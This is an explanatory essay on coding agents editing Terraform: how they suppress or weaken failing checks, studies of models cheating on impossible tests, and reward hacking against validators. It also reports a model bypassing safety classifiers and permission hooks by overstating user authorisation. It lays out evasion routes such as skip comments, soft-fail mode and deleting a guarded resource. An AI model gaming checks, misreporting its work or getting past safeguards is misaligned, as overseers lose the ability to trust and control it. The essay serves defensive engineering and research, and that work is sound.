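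Comparing the plans from before and after a repair can show more kinds of change, such as a wider firewall rule or a deleted backup setting. For an IAM policy, though, the plans show only that the text has changed, and a reader has to work out whether the access it grants has also changed.

The comparison also needs the real system's state. Alsaid and colleagues ran Terraform with made-up credentials and no contact with the cloud, so their plans couldn't show how a repair would affect live resources. One of their planted defects violated `CKV_AWS_16`, the same rule the shop's database failed. The reviewers judged the repair genuine, which was right for a database that didn't exist yet. A comparison using the shop's state would show that the same repair deletes the orders database.

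## Do coding agents switch off failing checks, and what prevents it?

Two of the shop's checks now conflict. Checkov fails the orders database until its block sets `storage_encrypted = true`, but adding that line produces a plan that deletes the database, which the shop's policy rule forbids. No edit to the block alone satisfies both checks. The agent can hand the problem to an engineer, who can make an encrypted copy of the database, or it can switch off one of the checks.

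Suppression means telling a tool to ignore a finding, weakening the check, or changing what happens when the check fails, instead of fixing the configuration. It differs from a deceptive fix, which gets past a check that still works as before.

No published study appears to have counted how often coding agents switch off failing checks on infrastructure code. On programming tasks built to tempt them to cheat, 2026 models did so at rates from under 2% to 57%, depending on the model and the test. Those rates are a poor guide to infrastructure work, but they are high enough to justify precautions, and the most dependable precautions work however often agents cheat.

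### What suppression looks like

The shortest form is a comment inside the block:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  # checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_16:Encrypting in place would delete the orders
  engine            = "postgres"
  instance_class    = "db.m7i.large"
  allocated_storage = 200
}
```

Checkov now lists the rule as skipped for this database, prints the reason if one was given, and no longer counts it as a failure. Trivy and TFLint support similar comments, and Trivy's can include an expiry date, after which Trivy reports the finding again.

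The other forms are further from the database block, and some are harder to spot.

| Form | Example at the shop | Where a reviewer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore comment | The comment above | The changed file, and Checkov's list of skipped rules |
| Advisory mode | Checkov runs with `--soft-fail`, which reports findings but always returns success | The pipeline file |
| Edited rule | The deletion rule gains an exception for `aws_db_instance.orders` | Wherever the shop keeps its rules |
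| Edited pipeline | The step that runs Checkov disappears or skips a folder | The pipeline file, or a missing job |
| Removed safeguard | Deletion protection changes from true to false | The changed file, and a small update in the plan |
| Deleted resource | The whole database block disappears | The plan, usually as a deletion |

A skip comment in Checkov turns off one rule for one resource. Adding the same rule to the skip list in Checkov's settings file turns it off for the whole project, including resources that nobody has created yet.

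The most drastic way to switch off a failing check is to delete the resource block it examines. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` guard is written inside that block, so deleting the block removes the guard too. Terraform also lets an author stop managing a resource without destroying it. The database would then keep running unencrypted, Checkov would have no block to examine, and the plan would show only that Terraform will stop managing the database. The shop's policy rule searches for the word "delete", so it wouldn't trigger.

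### When suppression is the right answer

Some findings are false alarms, and some correct ones aren't worth fixing. For a bucket that serves a public website, a comment that turns off the check and explains why the bucket is open is better than a check that always fails. Even the comment on the orders database could be right for a few weeks, because the reason it gives is true and an unencrypted database is better than a missing one while somebody arranges the copy.

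*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent designed to suppress some warnings. It uses GPT-4.1 mini to handle warnings that SonarQube, a code analyser, raises in Java projects. One part of the agent classifies each warning as true or false by checking whether the rule applies to the code, whether the developer may have broken it deliberately, and whether a fix would break something that works. Another part then fixes the true warnings and suppresses the false ones.

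In one project, SonarQube flagged a function for passing two versions to a comparison in reverse order. The agent looked up where both functions were used and found that the reversal was intentional, because one function returns the opposite of the other. It added a comment to suppress the warning. In another project, the documented fix was to delete a field that appeared unused, but a third-party library used that field to generate code, so deleting it would have broken the program.

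The agent judged 304 of 1,000 warnings to be false. The researchers checked 100 of those judgments by hand and agreed with 81. In the other 19 cases, the agent's comment silenced a valid warning.

None of the automatic checks could have caught those 19, because someone has to consider the reason for a suppression to tell whether it is a good one. Before accepting a change, the system builds the project, confirms that the warning has gone and no new ones have appeared, and runs the tests. A comment always removes the warning and doesn't change the program, so 303 of the 304 suppressions passed. A Checkov suppression comment would pass similar checks, because `terraform validate` and the plan both ignore it.

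Most of the warnings in that experiment concerned style and maintainability. Only 1.2% concerned vulnerabilities, so the error rate for security findings could well be different.

An agent can have a legitimate reason to edit a test. CodeCureAgent once corrected the line endings in a program's output, and a test that simulated Windows then failed because it expected the wrong ones. The agent repaired the test, and the researchers judged the result correct. A check that flagged every changed test would have flagged this repair as well as any tampering.

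### What infrastructure repositories show

There is little direct evidence on whether coding agents switch off failing checks. Barrak and colleagues labelled infrastructure pull requests from 2025 and early 2026 by what each one did, but they had no label for suppressed findings. A pull request that silenced a scanner could be labelled "fix" or "modify", along with ordinary work.

Their labels for risky changes come closest to measuring suppression. Among pull requests that developers opened with traces of an agent in the commits, an estimated 14.2% broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of people's pull requests. The difference could be due to chance and labelling errors. About a quarter of the agents' migrations and removals might have destroyed a resource that held data, though this label was less reliable. Neither figure measures suppression itself, because somebody may have asked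 for the permission to be granted or the old database to be removed.

Coding agents rarely edit the pipeline files that run such checks. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found that 7,817 (1.1%) of 711,923 file changes by five agents were to pipeline files, spread over 2,383 pull requests. Ghaleb didn't classify whether these edits weakened a check.

The study found that pipelines succeeded about as often after these edits (75.59%) as after other changes (74.87%), and it treats this as a sign of reliability. But the result doesn't show whether agents switch off failing checks, because a pipeline also succeeds if someone has removed the step that was failing.

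*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent's pull request in which a revision weakened a failing check. The pull request, to a Go project, failed to build because the project's linter didn't support the newer version of Go. The revision addressed the fault by updating the linter, but it also reduced the set of checks the linter ran and let the build continue despite linting failures. Agents were involved in 41.1% of the revisions in the study, so a person may have made this one.

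*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which pull requests with agent involvement more often added tests, while people more often modified and deleted existing ones. This is mildly reassuring, but most deleted tests are probably out of date, so the number of deletions is weak evidence about tampering by either group.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Researchers can measure cheating more cleanly by setting tasks that nobody can complete honestly, because any pass must then involve cheating. Impossible-LiveCodeBench does this by altering the visible tests in programming exercises. Some versions change one expected value so that it contradicts the instructions, and others include tests that contradict one another.

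*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), published in November, ran three Claude models on these tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%), and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the cheating was on tasks with one altered value. The models wrote programs that followed the instructions except on the one input the faulty test used, where they returned the wrong answer.

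The models could edit the test file, but none of their cheats left an edited test behind. They also failed every task with contradictory tests, which they could easily have passed by editing the file.

In an earlier part of the study, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, behaved differently. When its instructions didn't forbid editing tests, it changed a contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and disclosed the change each time, for instance as a typo correction. In another 12 runs, the instructions forbade editing tests and asked the model to report any that couldn't all pass. It reported the failure every time.

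Anthropic has tested its models on its own impossible coding tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's results, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, and 45.0% for the older Opus 4.6. A prompt against cheating lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

Figures from real use are far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in monitored internal use, the model in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (small programs that approve or refuse an agent's actions), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Both behaviours were aimed at finishing the user's task, and together they appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

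That percentage is only partly reassuring, because one task can involve hundreds of completions, and in most of them no check blocks the model. The share of blocked actions that the model tried to get around would be more useful, but the card's summary doesn't include it.

### How far these rates carry over

The rates from impossible tasks can't simply be applied to Terraform, for reasons that push in both directions.

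Most scanner findings have an honest fix, often a single line, so an agent has less reason to cheat. The shop's case is closer to the benchmark because no edit to the file can make both of its checks pass. Ghosh's results suggest that a frontier model in that position is more likely to stop, or to write something that only technically passes, than to alter the check itself. In infrastructure work, the second of these would be a deceptive fix.

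A suppression comment is easier to justify than an edited test. It is a documented feature, public repositories contain plenty of examples, and the agent adds it to a file it is supposed to edit. Whether it counts as cheating depends on what the engineer would have accepted, and models seem to cheat more when that is unclear. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating, found it far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. It also found that Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than their predecessors, but couldn't rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks.

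Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8% of Ghosh's tasks, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the same model cheated about 30% of the time on tasks designed to tempt it. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on those tasks.

Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it tentative. If the pattern holds, a low rate of shortcuts on a recognisable test is weak evidence that an agent will behave well on a company's live system.

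### Asking the agent not to

Adding one sentence to a model's standing instructions can greatly reduce cheating. Ghosh tested different sentences on 60 tasks where Sonnet 5.5 had cheated 22 times. The number of cheats fell to 8 with a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and to 6 with either a notice that a person would review the work or the sentence "This session is recorded." An instruction not to special-case the tests reduced it to 1. The model did as well as before on the unaltered tasks. A team could easily add a similar line telling the agent not to suppress a finding or edit a check without permission, and to stop and report if no honest change will pass.

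Instructions don't always work so well. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests from agents and found that the agents ignored explicit requests about logging 67% of the time. The paper suggests enforcing such requirements with linters. Part of the contrast may be that an agent can forget the extra work of logging but has to actively special-case a test. A team that relies only on a written instruction has no protection when the agent doesn't follow it.

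### Making suppressions visible

A finding can disappear from a scan because the resource now passes, because a comment skips it, because the rule did not run, or because the resource no longer exists. A team that already scans before and after each change to catch regressions can also have the pipeline report why each finding disappeared. This takes more work than searching the changes for the word "skip", but it catches suppressions that leave no comment. Both scans should use the scanner settings from the main branch, because a change to the settings could otherwise hide the difference.

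Each new suppression then needs a reason and a named owner who accepts the risk and will review it again. An expiry date also helps, since the comment on the orders database should be removed once the encrypted copy is in use. GitHub can require approval from particular people when a pull request changes particular files, which works better with a separate file of exceptions than with comments scattered through the configuration.

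The agent can draft the reason if asked. In Ghosh's study, when a final prompt asked the models to report what they had changed and why, their reports named the special case for all 55 cheats. Without that prompt, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. So a pull request template with a line for suppressed findings and weakened checks should reveal many such changes. The owner still has to judge the draft, because it can be wrong, as with CodeCureAgent's 19 mistaken suppressions.

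A second model can help find what a simple search misses. In Ghosh's study, fixed rules applied to records of the agents' actions caught 27 of the 55 cheats, while a language model reading the same records caught all 55. Each method also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules should do better on suppression comments, which have a set syntax, than on special cases hidden in program logic.

### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

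The shop could keep its policy rules and scanner settings in a separate repository where the agent's account has no write access, so that the agent can't weaken them.

The pipeline file needs the same protection. GitHub normally runs the version of a workflow in the pull request that triggers it, so an agent that removes the scan from the file also removes it from the checks on its own change. GitHub can require a job with a certain name to succeed before a merge, which catches a deleted job but not one that keeps its name and no longer runs the scanner. An organisation can close this gap by keeping the workflow elsewhere and requiring it for every repository.

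It is harder to stop an agent from adding ignore comments, because they go in the files it has to edit. These comments don't affect policy rules that check the plan, because the plan doesn't include them. The shop's deletion rule would give the same result whatever comment the agent wrote above the orders database.

### Credentials that can plan but not apply

The agent needs to run plans, but it doesn't need permission to apply them. A team can give the agent a cloud role that is mostly read-only and let only the pipeline use a second role that can create and delete resources. HCP Terraform has a permission level that lets a team start plans but not apply them.

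Even if such an agent disables every check on its own machine, it cannot delete the orders database directly. It could still delete it indirectly if it can merge its own pull request into a branch whose changes are applied automatically, so the limit has to cover merging too.

Planning also carries risks. Terraform runs provider plug-ins during a plan, a configuration can make it run other programs too, and the state it reads may contain passwords. A job that plans an agent's unreviewed changes should therefore have access to no stronger credentials than it needs.

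### Applying only the plan that people reviewed

Even with these limits, the pipeline should apply the saved plan that people reviewed instead of computing a new one. The commands are short:

```
terraform plan -out=orders.tfplan
terraform show orders.tfplan
terraform apply orders.tfplan
```

The saved plan file contains the proposed actions, a copy of the configuration and variable values, and a snapshot of the state. Edits the agent makes to the configuration after the review don't change this file. Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for confirmation, because choosing the plan counts as approval.

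Terraform uses two labels in the state to detect an out-of-date plan. The lineage is an identifier that Terraform assigns when it first creates the state, and the serial is a number that rises each time Terraform records a change. If the shop's plan dates from serial 41 and a colleague then resizes a server in the same state, the serial rises to 42. When the pipeline tries to apply the plan, Terraform finds that the serials differ and stops with the error "Saved plan is stale". Someone then has to make a new plan.

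The comparison is deliberately crude. Terraform doesn't check whether the colleague's change affects the database, so even a new label on an unrelated server makes the plan stale. This happens often in a busy system, and a team may be tempted to let the pipeline make a new plan and apply it immediately. That would remove the protection, because nobody would have reviewed the new plan. The pipeline could instead compare the new list of actions with the approved one and require another review if they differ. Dividing the system into several smaller states also makes stale plans less common.

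An agent that can replace the plan file could substitute a different plan after the review. To prevent this, the pipeline should create the plan, store it where the agent can't write, and check that the file hasn't changed before applying it.

### HashiCorp's operating model

In 2026, HashiCorp combined most of these measures into a recommended way of running agents on HCP Terraform. HashiCorp has a commercial interest in the design, which requires its product, but the division of labour is sensible. The agent writes configuration, explains it, runs validation and summarises the results. It shouldn't approve its own change, weaken a policy, hold broad credentials or reach production by another route.

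The agent writes each change on a feature branch, using modules the company has approved. A person approves the merge, which starts the usual HCP Terraform run, with its policy checks and pause for approval. The agent has its own identity, limited to one project, and never holds a cloud password. Each run gets a temporary credential that expires when the run ends. HashiCorp also recommends giving each agent a single workspace with its own state, so that a mistake can't spread to other systems, and keeping a record of every plan, policy result and approval.

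The company argues that an agent's own cycle of testing and retrying improves the work but is not a control, because a wrong change can pass the agent's own checks. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, recorded something similar in October. With a page of rules in the repository, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported in 11 of 36 steps that its task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass in those steps, but its work failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. Two of the rules conflicted on those tasks, and the agent followed one while Dhuri's tests assumed the other.

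HashiCorp's other advice is slightly at odds with this model. For its MCP server, HashiCorp suggests that an engineer ask an assistant to explain a run's policy failures, update the configuration to satisfy the policies, and repeat the checks. That request makes satisfying the policies the assistant's goal, rather than protecting whatever the policies protect. The separate permissions would stop the assistant from editing a policy, but not from finding a deceptive fix.

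No figures show whether this design works. HashiCorp gives none for violations, outages or attempts to bypass the controls. InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* describes the design approvingly but reports no measured effect. It also notes that Pulumi uses a similar design. Its agent, Neo, works within the permissions of the person who started it, runs previews and policy checks, and opens pull requests for people to review.

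The closest measurement of an enforced limit comes from another part of Dhuri's experiment, which used small web applications and a mock service instead of Terraform. Three coding agents faced temptations such as a destructive shortcut or a route marked as forbidden. In some runs, a gate in front of the service blocked and logged forbidden requests, using a simple filter with no language model. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped all 11 of their forbidden requests. Without it, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

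An error in the script that ran the test gave the two groups different instructions, so the numbers aren't a fair comparison of how often agents tried. They do show that the gate stopped the attempts it was built to recognise.

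## What happens when a model is trained against the validators?

So far, the validators have checked finished configurations. Developers can also use them during training, by rewarding a model when its answers pass. The model should then need fewer retries, but thousands of small updates may push it toward whatever the checks accept, including wrong answers. In the main experiment with Terraform, training greatly increased the number of configurations that Terraform could plan. The share that met the request rose much less, and most of that rise came before training included rewards from the validators.

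### 152,000 examples from repaired code

*TerraFormer* (Jana, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method developed at AWS. The researchers started with public Terraform code from 62,406 GitHub repositories and kept 117,520 configurations that used AWS. Many of these didn't work, so a commercial language model repaired them in loops of up to five turns, using the errors from `terraform validate` and then from the plan. That left 89,843 distinct configurations that Terraform could plan, about 59% of them thanks to repairs at the plan stage.

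For each configuration, the model then wrote a short plain-English request that the configuration would satisfy, and a Rego policy to check whether a configuration met the request. It produced a working policy in about 71% of cases. It also wrote alternative configurations for many of the requests, so that training would include more than one valid answer. The resulting dataset has 152,475 examples of writing new infrastructure, about 83% of them with a policy. Each of another 52,516 examples contains an existing configuration, an instruction to change it, the changed version and a new policy. The repair loops cost about $15,000.

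Each request here describes a file that already exists, so there is no unstated intent for the model to learn. In ordinary work, people write the request before the file exists and leave things out.

If a policy rejected the configuration it was written for, the model revised the policy. This test catches policies that are too strict, but not ones that are too lenient. Jana and colleagues told the model to cover every element of the request, and cloud experts gave 91% of a sample of 100 policies the top rating for capturing the request. That is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report running the policies on deliberately wrong configurations. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends this kind of stress test before training on a validator.

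The repair prompt allowed the model to remove whole resources so that a configuration would produce a plan. This does little harm to the original configurations, because the model wrote the requests afterwards. The alternative configurations are riskier because they were written after the request was fixed. They only had to produce a plan, pass the policy and differ from the original, so an alternative could omit something in the request that the policy didn't check.

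Even a few bad training examples may matter. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of their training examples contained cheating, and that later reinforcement learning made the cheating worse. The experts in the TerraFormer survey rated 96% of the configurations as closely matching their requests. The other 4% were probably imperfect matches, which are less harmful than examples of cheating.

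### Half marks for any plan

Jana and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the supervised stage, the models learned to imitate the example configurations. In the reinforcement learning stage, they wrote their own configurations, which received this reward:

```
0                              if validation fails
0.5                            if it validates but has no plan
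1 + rules passed / all rules   if Terraform can plan it
```

Suppose a user asks for a private, encrypted storage bucket that keeps old versions of files. The policy for this request has four rules: the bucket must exist, block public access, encrypt its contents and have versioning turned on. Three answers might score as follows.

| Configuration | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The right bucket, but its name comes from a variable without a value | Validates, but has no plan | 0.5 |
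| A network and no bucket | Has a plan, meets 0 of 4 rules | 1 + 0/4 = 1 |
| The right bucket without versioning | Has a plan, meets 3 of 4 rules | 1 + 3/4 = 1.75 |

The useless network gets half the maximum of 2, and twice as much as the first configuration, which needs only a name.

How much this matters depends on the other answers sampled for the same request, because the training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The three answers in the table average 1.08, so training would slightly discourage the network. If the other two had both failed at the plan, the average would be 0.67 and training would encourage the network, even though nobody asked for one. The half marks therefore do most harm on requests where few answers have a plan. They are also useful there, because if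 only complete success earned a reward, the model would have nothing to learn from when every answer fails.

The reward also doesn't measure effects on live systems. Jana and colleagues deployed nothing, so the plans presumably treated every resource as new, even when the task was to change an existing configuration. If a training example contained the shop's database and an instruction to encrypt it, the one-line edit would probably earn the full 2 points. Training would then reinforce that edit, even though applying it to the live database would delete the shop's orders.

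### More plans, and more wrong ones

Jana and colleagues tested the models on IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 tasks with human-written policies, allowing one attempt per task. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter model. "Correct" means that the configuration produced a plan and met the benchmark's policy. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Stage | Had a plan | Correct | Had a plan but wrong | Correct among those with a plan |
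|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58% | 15.50% | 124 | 36.4% |
| After supervised training | 56.99% | 24.23% | 150 | 42.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.93% | 31.44% | 190 | 43.1% |

Training doubled the number of correct answers. The last column shows that a configuration with a plan was also more likely to be correct after training than before, so the model did not learn to satisfy Terraform at the expense of the request. The gap between the share of configurations with a plan (which the paper calls deployability) and the share that were correct still widened, from 27 to 41 percentage points, because many more configurations had plans and more than half of those were wrong.

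Nearly all the improvement in the last column came from supervised training. Reinforcement learning then added 73 configurations with a plan and 33 correct ones, about the same proportion as before. So it mostly taught the model to get past the plan, and it neither harmed nor much improved the model's choice of what to build. Documentation had much the same effect on GPT-4o. (Some of the 190 may be the benchmark's fault, given its faulty rules.)

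A comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints that the model learned something specific to its training policies. On IaC-Eval, the trained model produced plans slightly more often than Sonnet, but 43% of its plans were correct, compared with 50% of Sonnet's. On the paper's own test set, where the policies came from the same process as the training data, the trained model led 26% to 21%.

The evidence for this is weak, though. Most models do better on familiar material, and the differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them. The 3-billion-parameter model also showed the opposite pattern. Reinforcement learning raised its share of correct plans on IaC-Eval from about a third to 44%, but didn't raise it on the paper's own test set.

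A documentation search and retries also helped the untrained 7-billion-parameter model that Jouini tested, so a team using a small model could try both before paying for training.

### A scanner outside the reward

The reward used other checks but not Checkov, so the Checkov results are the closest thing in the paper to an independent test. On IaC-Eval, the 14-billion-parameter model's configurations passed an average of 58.89% of Checkov rules before supervised training, 65.00% after it, and 69.34% after reinforcement learning.

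The supervised stage produced more than half of the gain, perhaps because the model imitated the commercial model's safer coding patterns. The reward could have contributed indirectly, since a policy that requires encryption rewards setting the same argument that Checkov checks for.

A model can have a high Checkov average even if few of its configurations are usable. On the paper's test set, Mistral 7B got only 2.70% of tasks right, but its Checkov average of 65.68% nearly matched the trained model's 66.98%. Chauhan also points out that the evaluation didn't look for regressions, which a rising average can hide. A gain on Checkov may not carry over to another scanner either, because Checkov and Trivy disagreed sharply in the tests by Vargas and colleagues.

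### RAISE and the limits of a better reward

*RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, September 2026) compared several rewards on a related task, training models to write access policies in Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar's tools can prove whether a policy ever allows a forbidden request, whereas tests can only check examples.

Each of the 5,800 scenarios in the main dataset has a list of checks. Ceiling checks limit the access a policy may grant, floor checks set the access it must grant, and liveness checks require that at least one legitimate request succeeds. A policy is correct if it is valid and passes every check. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on 375 test scenarios.

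| Training | Valid | Correct | Correct among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.07% | 2.67% | 5.9% |
| Supervised | 99.20% | 42.93% | 43.3% |
| Supervised, then a pass-or-fail reward | 98.93% | 43.47% | 43.9% |
| Supervised, then partial credit | 98.40% | 42.13% | 42.8% |
| Supervised, then RAISE-OC | 99.20% | 46.93% | 47.3% |

As with TerraFormer, supervised training accounted for most of the improvement. The partial-credit reward is stricter than TerraFormer's. A valid policy that passes no checks scores 0.15 out of 1 instead of half marks. A policy also scores 0.15 if it passes no ceiling checks, or if it passes neither a floor check nor a liveness check. Without this rule, a policy that denied everyone access could get credit for every ceiling check. But even this reward did no better than supervised training alone, which suggests that removing TerraFormer's half marks might not help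 much either.

RAISE-OC gives the model hints when all its answers to a request fail. With a pass-or-fail reward, this happened in 38.57% of groups of eight answers, which left the model with no better answer to learn from. In such cases, RAISE-OC picks up to four of the checks that failed most often. It adds the description of one check to the prompt, usually with an example of a request that the policy decided wrongly, and lets the model try again. It then updates the model as if the model had received only the original prompt, because the hints won't be available later. The resulting model solved 15 more test scenarios than one given only supervised training. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained only 6. Zhou and colleagues trained each version once, so luck may explain part of these gains.

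Giving the same kind of feedback to the model after training helped far more. One repair attempt using the failed checks and examples raised the supervised 9-billion-parameter model's score from 42.93% to 64.00%, while a retry after being told only that it had failed raised it to 45.33%. If a team can run the validator in production, training can therefore supplement the repair loop but is a poor replacement for it.

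RAISE-OC also raised the smaller model's score on another benchmark, CedarBench, from 39.37% to 43.44%. This is some evidence that the model learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. But the same three researchers helped create CedarBench, and they rewrote its requests with the prompt they had used for the training data, so the test is only partly independent.

Another of their tests shows how much a model can gain from learning one set of checks. On scenarios from a single invented organisation, the supervised model solved 7.81% unaided, 58.20% with the checks in its prompt, and 94.92% when it was instead trained on 1,024 cases from the organisation. The training probably taught the model, among other things, how the organisation's written requirements translate into checks, which is useful if the checks are right. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the same process produced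 both the rewards and the test, so their models may partly have learned how that process resolves ambiguous requirements.

### When wrong answers earn rewards

Experiments outside infrastructure show that training against a weak validator can lead a model to avoid the real task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained two copies of a model on puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". One copy's verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains by name would pass. The other copy's verifier renamed the trains first, which made such lists fail. Midway through training, a gap opened between the first copy's scores on the two verifiers and kept growing, while the second copy's gap stayed near zero.

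Weak tests did less damage in an experiment on ordinary code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. In the main experiment, about half of the answers that passed them but failed the extra tests were actually wrong. But the two groups of models did about equally well on new tasks. Wrong answers didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models had already made the same mistakes. At this scale, the main effect of the weak tests was to make measurements of progress misleading.

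One likely reason for the difference is that listing names was a shortcut that worked on every puzzle, while each weak Python test accepted different mistakes. Terraform may also have shortcuts that work broadly. For example, Terraform still produces a plan for an application with far too many permissions, and the application passes any rule that requires only that a permission policy exists. A model could therefore learn to grant broad access everywhere, but neither TerraFormer nor RAISE tested for this in Terraform.

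TerraFormer's model wrote a single answer and had no tools, so it could exploit only gaps in the checks. An agent trained with access to a terminal could also tamper with the checks themselves. The Qwen Team (2026) found in *The Verification Horizon* that coding agents under training looked up existing solutions and altered tests. A task-quality judge and monitoring of the agents' actions cut the share of benchmark tasks solved in these ways from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

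### How to test for intent

Someone could adapt the design of Helff and colleagues to Terraform. For each request, two people or models would each write a policy without seeing the other's work or the finished configuration. The researchers would use one policy to reward the model and the other only to score it during training. If the model kept improving on the first policy but not on the second, it would be learning to satisfy the first policy rather than the request. The second policy would need to test things that the first might omit, such as how broad a permission is.

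The validators left out of the reward should also differ from the ones used in it. A second scanner would help if the researchers compared its results rule by rule. For changes to existing systems, they could build the original configuration in a simulated cloud before planning the edit. The plan would then show any replacement, including the one caused by the shop's one-line edit.

People would still have to judge the answers, because two policies and two scanners can all miss the same problem. The experts in the TerraFormer survey rated training examples, not the trained model's output. A better study would show them real requests with configurations that passed every automatic check, some written by the model before reinforcement learning and some after, without revealing which were which. If the experts accepted a smaller share of the later ones, the training would have taught the model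 to satisfy the checks while meeting users' requests less well.

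## What do human approvers add?

In most pipelines, a person makes the final decision before apply. Approvers can know things that the files, the state and the plan don't contain, such as whether anybody needs the orders in the shop's database. That knowledge helps only if they notice that the plan would delete those orders. In experiments, people often approve harmful actions, particularly when they see only a short description or have already answered many approval requests.

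### What an approver sees

A request for approval can include the changed code, the plan, the findings from scanners and policy rules, and the agent's summary. For the shop's edit, the request would look roughly like this.

| Material | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code diff | One new line, `storage_encrypted = true` | That the database already exists |
| Plan | One database to destroy and one to create | That the old one holds two years of orders |
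| Findings | The encryption finding is gone, but the plan breaks the rule against deleting databases | Whether this deletion matters |
| Agent's summary | The effects that the agent noticed | Any that it missed |

An approver who reads only the code diff sees a sensible security fix. To judge the deletion in the plan, she needs to know what the database contains. She may also know that the shop's biggest sale starts tomorrow, that nobody has ever tested restoring a backup, or that the engineer who asked for encryption expected no outage.

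A team can write down some of this, but not all of it. For example, it can tag production databases so that a policy rule can recognise them.

### What merge rates show

In their October 2026 study, Barrak and colleagues compared how often maintainers merged infrastructure pull requests from people and from agents. They counted agent work as disclosed if an agent's account opened the pull request or its description carried an agent's signature, and as undisclosed if the only traces of an agent were in the commits.

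| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Difference from people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | |
| Agents, undisclosed | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Agents, disclosed | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

Automation bots, which mostly update dependencies, opened the rest of the 349,156.

Undisclosed agent work has the highest merge rate overall, yet maintainers merge it less often than people's work in the same repository. This can happen if agent work is concentrated in repositories with high merge rates. Suppose one repository merges 90% of people's pull requests and 86% of agents', while a stricter one merges 70% of people's and 66% of agents'. If people's work is split evenly between the two, its overall merge rate is 80%. If nine tenths of the agents' work is in the first repository, its overall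 rate is 84%, even though the agents' rate is 4 points lower than people's in each repository.

The real data fit this explanation. Maintainers merged 86.2% of people's pull requests in repositories that also had undisclosed agent work, compared with 75.6% in other repositories.

The cause of the gap within repositories is less clear. The agents' changes might be worse, or maintainers might look harder at work with an agent's name on it. The type of change doesn't explain the gap, and the maintainers' comments don't help much. Maintainers gave an explicit rejection in an estimated 2.8% of refused pull requests from undisclosed agents and 6.4% of those from disclosed agents. More than half of the undisclosed group and three quarters of the disclosed group had no stated reason. Two of the researchers read 60 refused agent pull requests and found that newer pull requests had replaced 12 of them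 and only 4 closures explicitly concerned the use of an agent.

Barrak and colleagues point out that merge outcomes measure whether changes were accepted, not whether they were good. Merge outcomes also don't measure how well the changes were reviewed. A reviewer who approved every change unread would have a merge rate of 100%, and so would a careful reviewer whose colleagues made no mistakes. To tell the two reviewers apart, researchers would need to know which changes were harmful and how many of those each reviewer stopped.

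Developers may also filter out bad agent work before anyone else sees it. Maintainers merged 86.6% of pull requests containing work from GitHub's Copilot when a developer had pushed the agent's commits, compared with 70.3% when the agent had opened the pull request itself.

The study is more useful as a guide to what reviewers should look for. About 24.1% of the agent pull requests that extended an existing module also broadened permissions, and many of these were probably deliberate. Maintainers merged undisclosed agent changes that broadened permissions nearly as often as they merged people's. They may have judged the permissions acceptable, or they may not have noticed them.

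Agents were about as likely as people to introduce settings that may waste resources or make a system harder to manage, such as oversized servers or logs that nobody deletes. In 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests, 10.4% of the agents' and 10.3% of the people's introduced at least one. The most common problem by far was a configuration with no shared, remote place to keep its Terraform state, which can work for years but cause trouble when somebody changes computers.

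### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how a coding agent deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club, the course platform he founded. He added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

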